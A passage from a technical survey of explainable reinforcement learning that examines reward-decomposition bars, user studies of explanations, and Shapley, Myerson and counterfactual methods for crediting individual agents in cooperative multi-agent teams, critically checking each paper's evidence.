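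Some tasks have ten or more reward types, so Juozapaitis and colleagues also define a shorter version, the minimal sufficient explanation. It lists the chosen action's largest advantages, using only as many as are needed to exceed its total disadvantage. Here that total is 1.5 + 0.5 = 2, and the collision advantage alone exceeds it. The explanation also lists the fewest disadvantages that would outweigh the listed advantages if the smallest of those advantages were left out, which shows that all of them are necessary. Here, leaving out collisions leaves no advantages, so the largest disadvantage, the later delivery, is enough. The short explanation is therefore "fewer collisions, despite a later delivery". If the collision advantage were only 1.7, the detour would still win by 0.1, but the short version would need all four bars.

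Reward decomposition needs a reward with meaningful parts and an agent trained on those parts, so it can't explain a finished agent that is available only as a black box.

### Bars that mislead

The bars are only as good as the separate values behind them. Juozapaitis and colleagues update each type like this:

$$Q_c(s,a) \leftarrow (1-\alpha)\,Q_c(s,a) + \alpha\,\big(r_c + \gamma\, Q_c(s',a^+)\big)$$

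Here $a^+$ is the action with the highest total value in the next state, and every type must use it. They prove that this procedure converges to the correct value for each type when the values are stored in a table.

An earlier method, HRA, calculates the values for each reward type as if the next action will be the best one for that type. In a small grid containing gold, treasure and cliffs, an HRA agent stood directly below a treasure and kept walking into a wall until the episode ended. The bars showed why. Taking the treasure would end the episode, while every other move seemed to leave both the gold and the treasure available. The gold values were calculated as if the agent would go for the gold next, and the treasure values as if it would go for the treasure, although it can do only one thing at a time.

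Another method, based on the learning algorithm SARSA, uses the next action the agent takes in training, including when it acts randomly to explore. Its bars therefore describe an agent that sometimes acts at random, even if the finished agent never does.

Juozapaitis and colleagues also used the bars to inspect agents in Lunar Lander. Near the landing pad, the agent's choices depended almost entirely on "shaping" rewards, which designers add to guide learning, and hardly at all on the penalty for crashing. For the HRA agent, some penalties had large positive values, which should be impossible, and the researchers traced this to the program that adjusts the network's parameters. Developers would want to know about both problems, but the evidence comes from case studies by the method's inventors. MacGlashan, Archer and colleagues (2022) extended the idea to actor-critic algorithms, also to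 help people design agents.

### A tank, four targets and 124 people

In *Mental Models of Mere Mortals with Explanations of Reinforcement Learning*, Anderson, Dodge and colleagues (2020) tested reward bars on 124 people recruited at Oregon State University. They excluded computer science majors and anyone who had taken an AI course. About half of the participants were engineering majors, and 78% had at least ten hours' experience of strategy games.

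The researchers built a simple strategy game so that everyone would judge the same decisions. The agent controls a tank in the middle of a map and must attack an object in one of the map's four quarters. It gains points for damaging or destroying enemies and loses points when it or its friends take damage. Large forts can take and deal more damage than small ones. After destroying an object, the tank moves to a new map with its remaining health.

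Each participant followed 14 of the agent's decisions in a session of about two hours. The researchers randomly assigned the sessions to four conditions:

- The control group saw the game and the agent's actions, but no explanation.
- The saliency group also saw which objects affected the agent's values most. To make these maps, the researchers changed a property of an object, such as its health or whether it was a friend, and not just a patch of pixels.
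- The rewards group saw bars for six types of reward, such as damaging an enemy fort or destroying a town.
- The fourth group saw both kinds of explanation.

At every decision, participants predicted the target before they saw the agent's choice and the explanation for it. The predictions therefore tested whether earlier explanations had taught them something they could apply to a new situation.

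At the end, participants described how the agent made its decisions. They earned 25% for each of four ideas: the agent acts consistently, tries to maximise its score, attacks enemies rather than friends, and prefers large, healthy targets. They also earned small bonuses for additional insights and lost a few points for most other errors. Two researchers independently coded a fifth of the answers, with 90.2% agreement, and one of them coded the rest.

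Participants who saw both reward bars and saliency maps gave significantly better descriptions than the control group (p = 0.005). The gap, estimated from the published variances, was about 23 points out of 100, but scores within each group varied widely, with a standard deviation of about 31 points. Participants who saw reward bars, with or without saliency maps, scored significantly higher than those who didn't (p = 0.012). The same comparison for saliency maps was not significant at the usual threshold (p = 0.086).

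Anderson and colleagues conclude that people needed both explanations for a significant improvement over none. Reward bars alone may still help, since a moderate benefit could easily go undetected with about 30 people per group. Also, a significant result for one group but not another doesn't establish that the two groups differ.

The scoring may also favour the reward bars. The researchers told participants that the bars showed the AI's prediction of its future score, and "it tries to maximise its score" is one of the four ideas scored. Of the 46 people who mentioned this idea, 36 had seen the bars, and some of those 36 may just have been repeating what the display was about.

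Better evidence for the bars comes from a flaw in the agent. It predicted heavy losses from damaging friends even when it was attacking an enemy, because it had been trained with the SARSA-based method and had sometimes attacked friends at random while exploring. Only eight participants noticed this, and all of them had seen the bars. The evidence for saliency maps is weaker. Fifteen participants noticed that the agent behaved differently when it was about to die, and ten of them had seen the maps, compared with the seven or eight expected by chance.

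### Better descriptions without better predictions

However, no group's predictions became more accurate over the 14 decisions, and the most accurate group changed from one decision to the next. On three decisions, the people with both explanations were the least accurate and the control group was the most accurate.

At one of these three, a participant with both explanations tried to weigh the tank's health, who was a friend and how healthy the enemies were, and chose the wrong target. A control participant chose the right one by assuming that the tank would attack the enemy with the least health. Under the scoring scheme, the agent actually prefers healthy targets, so a correct prediction doesn't prove that someone understands the agent.

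The reward bars seemed to help people predict how the agent would treat enemy tanks. The agent ignored tanks unless there was no other enemy, and in all three situations with an enemy tank, both groups with bars predicted better than both groups without. The six reward types cover forts, towns and cities but not tanks, which may be how people worked out that the agent ignored tanks. Still, 77% of all participants were wrong at one of these decisions. At another decision, where the agent's own health probably mattered, everyone who had seen only the bars was wrong.

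Anderson and colleagues argue that averaging over all 14 decisions would have hidden such differences. This is reasonable, but they found these patterns after seeing the results, and with 14 decisions and four groups, some striking patterns will appear by chance.

The explanations also took effort to use. In a standard workload questionnaire, people who had seen reward bars reported more mental demand than those who had seen only saliency maps, by about half a standard deviation. At every decision, the group with both explanations was slower than the control group by more than the sum of the delays from each explanation alone. In *Explaining Reinforcement Learning to Mere Mortals*, a shorter paper on the same experiment, Anderson, Dodge and colleagues (2019) counted 17 occasions when someone in this group ran out of time, compared with ten in the other three groups combined. They suggest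 offering explanations on demand, since at four decisions at least three quarters of the control group predicted correctly without any.

*Transparency and Explanation in Deep Reinforcement Learning Neural Networks* (2018), an earlier experiment with a Pac-Man agent, also found that people who saw saliency maps of the important objects predicted the agent's behaviour about as well as people who saw ordinary screenshots.

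### Who did what in a team

The most detailed user tests for teams of agents are in *Explaining Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Policies*, by Boggess, Kraus and Feng. Each agent in these teams acts on its own observations and the agents share no clock, so the order of two agents' tasks is often unknown.

Their summary of a run is a diagram with a node for each task, labelled with the agents that completed it. The algorithm goes through each agent's tasks in order and draws an arrow from each task to the next. A task that several agents complete together has a single node, which links their sequences. Finally, the algorithm deletes every arrow that the others imply. If robot A picks up a parcel and then delivers it, and robot C opens the door, the diagram has an arrow from picking up the parcel to delivering it, but none from opening the door to delivering the parcel, because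 no single robot did both.

Users can also ask when certain agents do a task, why they don't do it under given conditions, and what happens after a task. To answer a "when" question, the program collects diagrams from many runs and describes each point in the diagrams with yes-or-no conditions, such as "the parcel has been picked up". It then searches for the shortest logical formula that separates the points where the agents complete the task from the others. A template turns the formula into a sentence, using "must" for conditions whose order is known and "may" for the rest. For the couriers, the answer could be that A must pick up the parcel before delivering it and that C may need to open the door.

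In the first user study, 20 people answered six questions with these summaries and six with a version of an older single-agent method, which showed a separate flowchart for each agent. The questions included which robots could do a task and whether one task always had to come before another. On average, participants got 4.25 out of 6 right with the new summaries and 3.1 with the flowcharts, a significant difference. Participants knew their scores when they rated the explanations, but of seven ratings, including understanding, satisfaction and trust, only completeness was significantly higher for the new summaries.

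Part of the gain may come from the layout. Participants saw a table of who did which task and a list of rules about the order, instead of the new diagrams. With the older method, they had to compare several flowcharts.

In the second study, 21 people used explanations to make predictions in a search-and-rescue task. They made significantly more correct predictions with the new method's explanations than with the older method's for all three kinds of question, by between 2.2 and 3.0 standard deviations, and gave the new explanations significantly higher scores on all seven ratings. Differences this large are unusual in user studies. The older method never lists conditions or tasks that are merely possible, so questions that depended on these would have been very hard to answer with it. Neither study included a group without explanations, so the results show that the new method is better than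 an adapted single-agent one, but not how much either helps.

Larger teams are harder to explain. With nine agents and seven tasks, the new diagrams had eight nodes and the flowcharts had 534, but each diagram covered only one run, while the flowcharts covered 100. Each of the 100 runs produced a different diagram, so none was typical. For a warehouse with four robots and 19 tasks, the answer to a "when" question contained no certain conditions and 153 possible ones, which no user could make sense of.

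These explanations don't show users how much each agent contributed. The summaries record which agents completed a task together, which is useful for assigning work, but they don't show what the team would have achieved without a given agent. In the courier example, C appears only in a "may" clause, although its Shapley value of 6.67 is the highest in the team. The diagram for a run in which A delivers also doesn't show that B could have delivered instead.

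### Eight experts and a causal graph

*CausalXRL* (Zhang, Papenhausen and Mueller, 2026) explains an agent's strategy with a graph of cause and effect. Its main example is MicroRTS, a simplified strategy game in which two players gather resources, produce units and fight. Experts first choose a few important quantities, such as each side's number of barracks or long-range units. For every pair of quantities, a statistical model estimates how raising the first would change the second while the others stay the same. The program draws an arrow between the two if at least 97.5% of the estimates have the same sign. One graph covers all recorded games, and others describe single situations.

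The arrows show real causes only under the strong assumption that the chosen quantities include everything that influences both ends of an arrow. Zhang and colleagues describe the graphs as models of the agent's behaviour, not of its internal reasoning. To test fidelity, they used the graphs to predict the agent's actions. The predictions were 86.0% accurate in a small version of MicroRTS, compared with 80.3% for a decision tree. In cart-pole, the tree was more accurate, with 94.1% against 91.4%.

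They then tested the graphs on eight people with at least seven years' experience of strategy games. Each expert predicted what would happen a few steps after a given situation, once with the graph and once with SHAP scores for the features. All eight answers were correct with the graph, and four of eight were correct with the SHAP scores. If each expert answered one question per condition, four did better with the graph and none did worse. A split this one-sided, in either direction, would happen by chance about one time in eight.

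The conditions also differed in more than the explanation, since experts could look at earlier states only when they didn't have the graph. Zhang and colleagues call the study exploratory and say it was too small for firm quantitative conclusions.

Average ratings were mostly above 4 out of 5, but one expert misread the graph. It had arrows in both directions between two kinds of unit, showing that each reduced the other, and the expert took this for a contradiction. The experimenter explained that the player had to choose which kind to produce, but someone using the graph alone wouldn't have that help.

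### What-if explanations without users

Reward bars compare two actions in the same situation, while a what-if explanation shows a different situation in which the agent would have acted differently. *Explaining Reinforcement Learning Decisions in Self-adaptive Systems* (Gajcin, Rosero and Dusparic, 2026) presents EARL, a software library with four ways of finding such situations.

One of them, GANterfactual-RL, uses a neural network to turn the current state into a similar one that leads to another action. The other three are versions of RACCER, which searches for states the agent could reach. RACCER prefers states that are few steps away, likely under the agent's policy, and reliably reachable despite chance events. Two versions look for future actions that lead to such a state, and the "Rewind" version changes past actions.

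Gajcin and colleagues applied all four methods to an agent that moves bicycles between five stations in a simulated bike-sharing system. As in HIGHLIGHTS, they chose states with a large gap in value between the best and worst actions. Each method found an explanation for 99% of the 100 states chosen.

| Method | Time per explanation | Features changed | Plausible states |
|---|---|---|---|
| GANterfactual-RL | under 1 millisecond | 69% | 82% |
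| RACCER, tree search | 191 seconds | 31% | 100% |
| RACCER-Advance | 35 seconds | 57% | 100% |
| RACCER-Rewind | 71 seconds | 59% | 100% |

The fastest method needs about 14 hours of training before use, and it sometimes produces impossible states, such as a station with more bikes than it can hold. The other methods are slow for an operator who wants an immediate answer.

The third column is more worrying for users, because it shows that even the best method changes about 12 of a state's 38 features on average. It is hard to learn from an explanation that the agent would have acted differently if 12 things had been different. The difference in action could also be trivial. An action specifies two stations and a number of bikes, and any change counts, so the alternative might be to move six bikes instead of five.

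All of this evidence comes from calculations. Gajcin and colleagues acknowledge that they didn't measure whether the explanations are useful to people, and they recommend user studies as the next step.

### How often researchers test explanations on people

Of the 238 works that Saulières counts as part of this field, only 55 (23%) tested their explanations in a user study. The number that compared their explanations with another method's is also 55, but it is unclear how many works did both.

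The count of user studies also gives equal weight to studies that ask people to rate their satisfaction and studies that test their predictions. The first study of team summaries shows that people's answers can improve while their ratings barely change. Higher ratings without better predictions are a greater risk in practice, because people may then trust the agent more without good reason.

None of the experiments above tested whether people understand how much each agent contributed to a team's result. Chen and colleagues surveyed 36 people about their masked agents, but most of the evidence on contribution scores comes from calculations and simulated teams.

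## Shapley values for agents: predators chasing prey and apple harvesters

In the courier example, the value of every possible team was known in advance. With trained networks, researchers have to measure these values by running the team with some members disabled. Heuillet, Couthouis and Díaz-Rodríguez (2021), in *Collective eXplainable AI*, did this to explain teams that were already trained, whereas earlier work had used Shapley values to train agents.

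### Sampling teams instead of trying them all

To score agent i, the algorithm draws a random coalition that includes i and runs two episodes, one with the whole coalition and one with i left out. The difference in return is one sample of what i adds. The estimate is the average over M such pairs:

$$\hat\varphi_i = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M}\big(r^{m}_{+i} - r^{m}_{-i}\big)$$

Scoring all n agents takes 2Mn episodes. For five agents and M = 1,000, that is 10,000 episodes, which took about ten hours on a six-core processor. Heuillet and colleagues describe the amount of computation as depending only on M, but by their own count it also grows with the number of agents. If exact values need 1,000 episodes per coalition, sampling with the same M reduces the total only from 8,000 episodes to 6,000 for three agents, but from more than a billion to 40,000 for twenty.

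The Shapley value gives every coalition size the same total weight, so the algorithm has to pick a size at random and then a random coalition of that size. If it drew all coalitions equally often, robot C would get 7.5 instead of 6.67 and each courier 2.5 instead of 1.67. The scores would then add up to 12.5, although the team earns only 10. Heuillet and colleagues say only that the subset is random. *Rollout-based Shapley Values for Explainable Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, a 2024 follow-up by Ruggeri, Emanuelsson and colleagues, gives the correct probabilities.

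### Three predators and one prey

In the first experiment, three predators chase one prey around a flat arena with obstacles. The prey's top speed is 1.3 and the predators' is 1.0, so no predator can catch it by speed alone. The predators share a reward for catching the prey and lose points for hitting obstacles or the edge of the screen.

Heuillet and colleagues trained five such teams and counted each predator's catches over 2,000 episodes per team. The predators had the same speed and training, yet some caught the prey much more often than others. This can happen because the reward is shared, so a predator receives it even for catches in which it had no part. Ranking the three predators by Shapley value, with random actions for absent predators, gave the same order as ranking them by catches.

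To check the sampling, they also calculated values from all eight coalitions, running each 1,000 times. The sampled values differed from these by 5% on average. Either the program drew coalitions with roughly the right frequencies, or a predator's contribution in this task depends so little on its teammates that the frequencies hardly affect the values.

In the next experiment, the predators had top speeds of 0.2, 0.8 and 2.0. Faster predators had higher Shapley values, and the values again tracked how much prey each predator caught. The sampling error was 8% for the two faster predators and 53% for the slowest. The slowest predator's value was close to zero, so even a tiny error is a large percentage of it. The errors didn't put the ranking in doubt, but a developer who wants to know whether a weak agent helps slightly or does slight harm would need many more samples.

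When Ruggeri and colleagues repeated the experiment with their own predators and the same three speeds, the catches were not proportional to the speeds. The Shapley values still closely matched the catches. This is a better test of the values than an experiment in which speeds, catches and values all agree.

Catиches are an odd standard for judging Shapley values, though, because if the two always agreed, counting catches would be enough and would take less computation. Shapley values are worth computing when they differ from such simple counts, as they do for robot C, which never carries a parcel but has the highest value in its team. A predator that cuts off the prey's escape without ever catching it would be a similar case, but none of these experiments isolates one.

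### A harvester that harvests nothing

Harvest is a game in which agents collect apples on a grid of 39 by 15 cells. A tree stops producing apples once all of its apples have been picked, so a greedy team collects fewer in total. Heuillet and colleagues trained six agents, the default number, and calculated their Shapley values by making the agents left out of each coalition stand still.

Five agents had roughly equal Shapley values, and Agent 5's was close to zero. The researchers watched the game and saw Agent 5 wandering without picking apples and sometimes bumping into the edge of the map, which loses points. When they removed it, the team's return stayed at about 450 and the other agents' values hardly changed. This is the most useful result in the paper, since the return alone did not show that one of the six agents was contributing almost nothing.

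They infer that training five agents might be enough. This is plausible but untested, because they removed an agent from a team of six and did not train a team of five. The removal is also weaker evidence for the Shapley values than it seems, because the sampled pairs already include some in which the whole team plays with and without Agent 5, so a value near zero makes a stable return likely. And they removed only the agent with the low score. If the others pick the apples that a missing agent leaves behind, removing one of the five productive agents might barely reduce the return too.

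The researchers also tracked the Shapley values during training. The average value rose and fell with the team's total reward because the values add up to the team's result. The individual values were more informative. When a measure of equality between the agents dipped after 2,000 training episodes, they showed that Agent 3 was contributing less than the rest. Calculating the equality measure requires each agent's own reward, whereas calculating Shapley values requires only the total. Shapley values don't capture when in an episode the rewards arrive, so they can't show whether the harvesting is sustainable.

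Harvest is also not purely cooperative, because each agent collects its own apples. *Explaining Decisions of Agents in Mixed Motive Games* (2025) argues that Shapley values are insufficient for such games. Adding up everyone's apples hides any conflict over them. An agent that takes 50 apples its neighbours would otherwise have picked adds nothing to the full team's total but leaves its neighbours with 50 fewer.

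### What an absent agent does

Heuillet and colleagues tried three ways to replace an absent agent's actions: doing nothing, acting at random, and using the actions of a randomly chosen teammate who is present.

In Harvest, the choice of stand-in can change an agent's score by more than half. Scores with idle stand-ins differed by 73.1 reward units on average from scores with what the paper calls "random player action", which apparently means the teammate's actions. Scores with random actions differed from those same scores by only 20.5, so scores with idle and random stand-ins must have differed by at least 52.6. A typical score with idle stand-ins is about 90, since five productive agents share a return of about 450.

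Heuillet and colleagues report that the agents compared with one another in much the same way under all three methods of handling an absent agent. That is reassuring for their teams, but the same agreement isn't guaranteed for others. Suppose that an absent robot C presses buttons at random and opens the door in half of all episodes, while couriers acting at random never deliver anything. C's value falls from 6.67 to 3.33 and each courier's rises from 1.67 to 3.33, so all three robots now look equally important even though no policy has changed.

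The paper recommends doing nothing as the most faithful option. Its argument is that randomly moving agents hit walls and kill trees, and that these losses push the scores down. For exact Shapley values, this can't be the reason. Their total is the full team's return, which no stand-in affects, minus that of a team of stand-ins. If random agents did worse than idle ones, the scores measured against them would be higher in total, not lower. A likelier reason is that agents moving at random pick some apples by accident, while idle agents pick none. (The paper's explanation could still hold for its sampled scores if the program drew coalitions with the wrong frequencies, since those scores need not add up.)

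An absent agent can "do nothing" in more than one way. Ruggeri and colleagues also scored three agents that each control the tilt of one antenna on a mobile-phone mast. The obvious way to do nothing was to keep the same tilt, which was a permitted action, but they cut the absent agent's antenna power to zero instead. In one episode, antenna 0 had the highest score even though antenna 2 gave a larger share of its users a good signal. Antenna 0 covers the largest area, so switching it off does the most damage. The scores therefore measure how much the network depends on each antenna, not how well each agent tilts it. If the researchers had kept the absent agent's tilt unchanged, an agent whose antenna was already at the best angle would have scored about zero.

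No stand-in is neutral, and the right one depends on what the reader wants to know. An idle stand-in suits an operator who wonders what would happen if a robot were parked, provided the parked robot doesn't block a doorway. Random actions show what the agent's training has achieved. A teammate's actions show whether the agent does anything another agent couldn't, so a competent but replaceable agent will score close to zero. This option is undefined when there is no teammate to copy. Heuillet and colleagues suggest that the public may see the scores as each agent's "intrinsic" value, but the scores depend too much on the stand-in to be intrinsic to the agent.

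### Scores below zero

The stand-in also determines what a negative score means. *MACIE* (Weinberg, 2025) presents a program that scores agents against random actions, measures teamwork and writes short explanations in English. In tests on four small tasks, seven of the ten agents had negative scores.

| Task | Team's result | Agent 1 | Agent 2 | Agent 3 | Implied result of a random team |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
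| Grid navigation | 7.69 | 4.87 | 5.33 | – | −2.51 |
| Cooperative navigation | −73.44 | −6.60 | −9.41 | −10.46 | −46.96 |
| Predators and prey | 0.00 | −8.33 | 3.33 | – | 5.00 |
| Traffic lights | −4.53 | −1.08 | −0.54 | −0.71 | −2.20 |

The last column is not in the paper. It is the team's result minus the sum of the scores.

A negative score here means that the agent did worse, averaged over coalitions, than one acting at random. It doesn't mean that the team would be better off without the agent. A traffic light with a negative score may still be far better than one stuck on red. The agents in these tests were not trained but followed simple greedy rules with a preset level of skill. Judging by the last column, a random team would have beaten them in three of the four tasks. Most of the negative scores therefore reflect poor policies across the whole team rather than one bad agent.

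MACIE also converts the scores into percentages of the sum of their absolute values, so negative scores look the same as positive ones. In the predator task, Agent 1's contribution is listed as 71.4%, even though the result was zero and Agent 1 had made it worse. A reader who saw only the percentages would think Agent 1 was the better of the two predators.

Weinberg says that MACIE attributes outcomes accurately, citing an average absolute score of 5.07 and a standard deviation below 0.05 across repeated runs. The average shows only that the scores are not close to zero, and the standard deviation shows that they are repeatable, which they could be even if they were wrong. An exact check would have been easy, because teams of two or three agents have only four or eight coalitions. MACIE instead samples 12 or 15 coalitions, and the paper presents this as a saving. The closest thing to a test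 of accuracy is in the grid task, where the more skilled agent correctly got the higher score, but this order would also occur half the time by chance.

The text also contradicts the scores in places. It says the three agents in cooperative navigation improve the result by 6.60 to 10.46, but the table gives these numbers with the opposite sign. It later calls the traffic lights' scores positive. The measure of teamwork also has a problem with signs. It takes the team's result, subtracts the sum of what each agent achieves among random teammates, and divides by the larger of the two. When both are negative, the division flips the sign. Weinberg reads the score of 0.461 for cooperative navigation as a team 46% better than the sum of its members, but under the printed formula it means the team did worse. MACIE's numbers may be correct, but the paper doesn't establish that.

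### From an average to a single moment

Heuillet and colleagues state that their Shapley values can't explain a particular episode or action. The two episodes in a pair may start from different positions, and the prey may move differently in each, so the difference in return between them reflects luck as well as the agent's contribution. Averaging over many pairs removes the luck, but it also removes everything specific to one episode.

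Ruggeri and colleagues get round part of this with two changes. Both episodes in a pair start from the state s that they want to explain, and both use the same random seed, so chance events are the same until the agents' behaviour diverges. The value of coalition C is the undiscounted return that it can expect from there:

$$v(s,C) = \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty} r_t \,\Big|\, s_0 = s,\ \pi_C\Big]$$

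Here $\pi_C$ is the team's policy when all agents outside C do nothing. Putting this into the Shapley formula gives every agent a score in every state.

They tested the estimates in a predator task where the prey always follows the same path from a given start, so running each coalition once gives its exact value. Over 1,000 episodes, the estimates were consistently closer to the exact values than the credit learned by the agents' training algorithm, which was barely better than random numbers. The test was easy because each predator had only four coalitions to sample, but unlike MACIE's test, it had a known answer.

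In one recorded episode, the finer scale shows when a predator stopped contributing much. At the start, all three predators were far from the prey, and predator 1, the closest, had a slightly higher score than the others. From the fifth step onwards, predator 0's score was almost zero because the other two were in a position to catch the prey. Ruggeri and colleagues suggest that an operator could switch off an agent at such a point to save energy.

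The scores of predators 1 and 2 also dropped sharply just before the catch. The paper gives two reasons: either predator could have caught the prey alone, and the prey might have bumped into one that was standing still. Only the second reason can explain a fall in the total score. Two agents that can replace each other still share the credit, as the couriers do, and the total shrinks only if a completely idle team would have done nearly as well.

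The absent predator does nothing from state s until the end of the episode, so its score covers everything it would have done in that time. The scores therefore still don't explain individual actions. The method also needs a simulator that can return to any chosen state. Where none exists, the researchers propose learning a model of the environment, which would add its own errors.

*Understanding Action Effects through Instrumental Empowerment in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Selmonaj, Štrupl and colleagues, 2025) scores actions without using rewards or removing agents. The method processes the agents' actions one at a time, in various orders, and measures how each action changes the policies of teammates who have not yet acted. Suppose courier A is equally likely to wait or go forward, which is an uncertainty of 1 bit. If robot C opens the door and A's probability of going forward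 rises to 90%, the uncertainty falls to 0.47 bits, and C's action gets credit for the difference of 0.53 bits. A second version of the score measures whether an action brings teammates' preferences closer together.

Certainty is only a proxy for success, because a teammate can become very sure of a bad move. Selmonaj and colleagues therefore compare their scores with the agents' value functions, and find that some helpful actions make teammates more certain while others keep their options open. This makes it hard to tell from a score whether an action helped without some knowledge of the task. The method also needs the agents' action probabilities, and an observer who sees only the chosen actions would have to estimate them.

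### Using what is known about the team

Besides sampling, another way to avoid trying every coalition is to use Myerson values, which are Shapley values for a game in which a graph shows which players can affect each other. Angelotti and Díaz-Rodríguez (2022) do this in *Towards a more efficient computation of individual attribute and policy contribution*. If a coalition splits into parts with no links between them, its value is the sum of the values of the parts, so a program can reuse the values of small groups and skip many simulations.

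The example is a fight between two teams, each with a warrior who attacks, a mage who puts enemies to sleep and a priest who heals. The players in the Shapley calculation are the three agents' policies and four attributes of each agent, such as maximum health and attack power. These 15 players form 32,768 coalitions. An agent whose policy is absent does nothing, and an absent attribute is set to zero. A warrior with zero health is dead from the start, so coalitions that differ only in its policy or attack power don't need to be simulated separately. This leaves about 1,000 simulations and makes the calculation 19 to 66 times faster. Of 240 Myerson values, only one differed significantly from the corresponding Shapley value.

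The values of the policies learned by reinforcement learning show how much an agent's importance depends on the opponent:

| Opposing team | Warrior's policy | Mage's policy | Priest's policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does nothing | 0.83 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Acts at random | 0.75 | 0.53 | 0.29 |
| Follows fixed priorities | 0.72 | 0.45 | 0.02 |
| Uses the same learned policies | 0.07 | 0.90 | 0.11 |

Against a passive enemy, there is no need to put anyone to sleep or heal wounds, so only the warrior matters. When both teams use the learned policies, the mage matters most.

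These numbers are far smaller than the values for maximum health, which are around 30 to 37 per agent. The gap again comes from the stand-in, together with the scoring. A team without health loses in the first round and scores 0, a draw scores 100, and even a win after 30 rounds scores only 103.3. Against random opponents, the learned policies scored 101.7, while a healthy team that did nothing scored 96.7. The policies therefore added about 5 points, and the rest of the credit went to health. Angelotti and Díaz-Rodríguez call the importance of health a triviality.

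The saving depends on an expert drawing the graph correctly. If an attribute is placed too high in the hierarchy, the program treats everything below it as worthless whenever that attribute is absent, which spoils the results. Placing it too low only slows the calculation. A missing link can be just as harmful. In the building without a door, either courier can deliver the single parcel. If the graph has no link between them, the calculation values the pair at 10 + 10 = 20 and gives each courier 10 instead of 5. A graph also helps little when most players affect each other. For the original courier team, a correct graph would link C to both couriers but not the couriers to each other, and would save one simulation out of eight.

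*Agents that Matter* (2026) applies Myerson values to teams of language-model agents, with a graph of who communicates with whom. For very large populations, *Attributing Emergence in Million-Agent Systems* (2026) does without coalitions altogether. It moves all agents gradually from a baseline to their actual states and credits each agent with the part of the change in the outcome that its own movement causes:

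$$\phi_i = \sum_d (z_{i,d} - z^0_d)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial f}{\partial z_{i,d}}\big(z^0 + \tau(z - z^0)\big)\,d\tau$$

Here $z_{i,d}$ is feature d of agent i's state, $z^0$ is the baseline and f is the outcome. Like Shapley values, the scores add up to the difference between the actual outcome and the baseline outcome. In a test with 10,000 agents, evaluating the integral at ten points took a fraction of a millisecond and gave an error of 0.1%. But f must be a differentiable formula, and the return of a predator team or an apple harvest comes from a simulator that usually provides no such formula. The baseline $z^0$ also serves as the stand-in, so a different baseline can give the same agents different scores.

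## Credit during training and importance afterwards: removing one agent at a time

Heuillet and colleagues scored agents that had finished learning. Training algorithms have to estimate contributions while agents are still learning, because a shared reward gives each agent poor feedback on its own actions. One of the oldest methods compares the team's reward with what it would have been if one agent had acted differently. Researchers have since used the same comparison to explain trained teams.

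### Why a team reward teaches so little

Suppose robot B is spinning in a corner when A delivers the parcel. B also receives the team's reward of 10, so it may learn to keep spinning. Sunehag, Lever and colleagues (2017), in *Value-Decomposition Networks For Cooperative Multi-Agent Learning*, call this a spurious reward. Controlling the whole team with a single network avoids the problem but can produce "lazy" agents. If one of two footballers shoots badly, the team does worse whenever that player shoots, so the player learns to stop and never improves.

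Both problems get worse in larger teams, where most of the reward has nothing to do with any particular agent.

### Changing one action

Difference rewards, which David Wolpert and Kagan Tumer introduced around 2001, give each agent its own signal. With $\mathbf{a}$ for the joint action and $c_i$ for a default action, such as standing still, agent i receives

$$D_i = r(s,\mathbf{a}) - r\big(s,(\mathbf{a}_{-i},c_i)\big)$$

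This holds the state and the other agents' actions fixed. The second term doesn't depend on what agent i did, so any change in i's action that raises $D_i$ raises the team reward by the same amount. B now earns nothing for spinning, because the parcel would have arrived without it.

Foerster, Farquhar and colleagues (2017), in *Counterfactual Multi-Agent Policy Gradients*, point out two difficulties. Somebody has to choose the default action, and each agent needs an extra simulation at every step. Their algorithm, COMA, avoids both. It trains a central critic, a network that estimates the action value Q of the whole team's joint action, and compares the agent's action with its own average behaviour:

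$$A_i(s,\mathbf{a}) = Q(s,\mathbf{a}) - \sum_{a'_i}\pi_i(a'_i\mid\tau_i)\,Q\big(s,(\mathbf{a}_{-i},a'_i)\big)$$

Here $\tau_i$ is what agent i has observed and done so far. The state and the teammates' current actions again stay fixed, and after this step everyone follows the current policies. Suppose a courier is at the door, C opens it with probability 0.8, and this is the last chance to deliver. Opening is worth 10 and waiting is worth 0, so the average is 8. C's credit is +2 if it opens the door and −8 if it waits.

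These are sensible signals for learning, but they disappear once C has learned. If C always opens the door, its action is the same as its average behaviour, so COMA's formula gives it a credit of 0, even though it is the most important robot in the building.

### Dividing the team's value

Value decomposition doesn't remove or replace anything. The value decomposition network (VDN) of Sunehag and colleagues assumes that the team's action value is a sum of individual values:

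$$Q_{tot}(\boldsymbol{\tau},\mathbf{a}) = \sum_i Q_i(\tau_i,a_i)$$

The algorithm adjusts all the $Q_i$ together so that their sum predicts the team's return. After training, each agent picks the action with the highest $Q_i$, which also maximises the sum.

The learned parts can look like individual contributions. In a game called Fetch, two players carry objects to a drop point, and the team earns 3 points for each pickup and 5 for each drop-off. In the game that Sunehag and colleagues show, each player's $Q_i$ generally rose before their own pickups and drop-offs, although the training reward did not indicate which player had earned the points.

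However, the method doesn't guarantee this. If someone added 5 to all of A's values and subtracted 5 from all of B's, the total and both robots' choices would stay the same, but A would seem to be worth more. Rashid, Samvelyan and colleagues (2020), in *Monotonic Value Function Factorisation for Deep Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, note that each $Q_i$ is, strictly speaking, a "utility", because it doesn't estimate any return on its own.

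Their algorithm, QMIX, replaces the sum with a mixing network whose weights depend on the state. The only restriction is that raising one agent's value must never lower the total:

$$\frac{\partial Q_{tot}}{\partial Q_i} \ge 0 \quad\text{for every agent } i$$

This covers many more tasks than a sum, but not those in which an agent's best action depends on what a teammate is doing at the same moment. Redundant agents create such tasks. Imagine the two couriers in a building without a door, where each trip costs 1 and delivering the single parcel earns 10:

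| | B stays | B goes |
|---|---|---|
| A stays | 0 | 9 |
| A goes | 9 | 8 |

If training covers all four cases equally often, the closest sum gives 2.5 when both stay, 6.5 when one goes and 10.5 when both go. Both couriers therefore go, and the team earns 8 instead of 9. QMIX can't represent this table exactly either, because going is better for A only if B stays. *The price of decentralization in managing engineering systems through multi-agent reinforcement learning* (2026) identifies the same limitation for machines with a spare component, where repairing one of the two may be enough.

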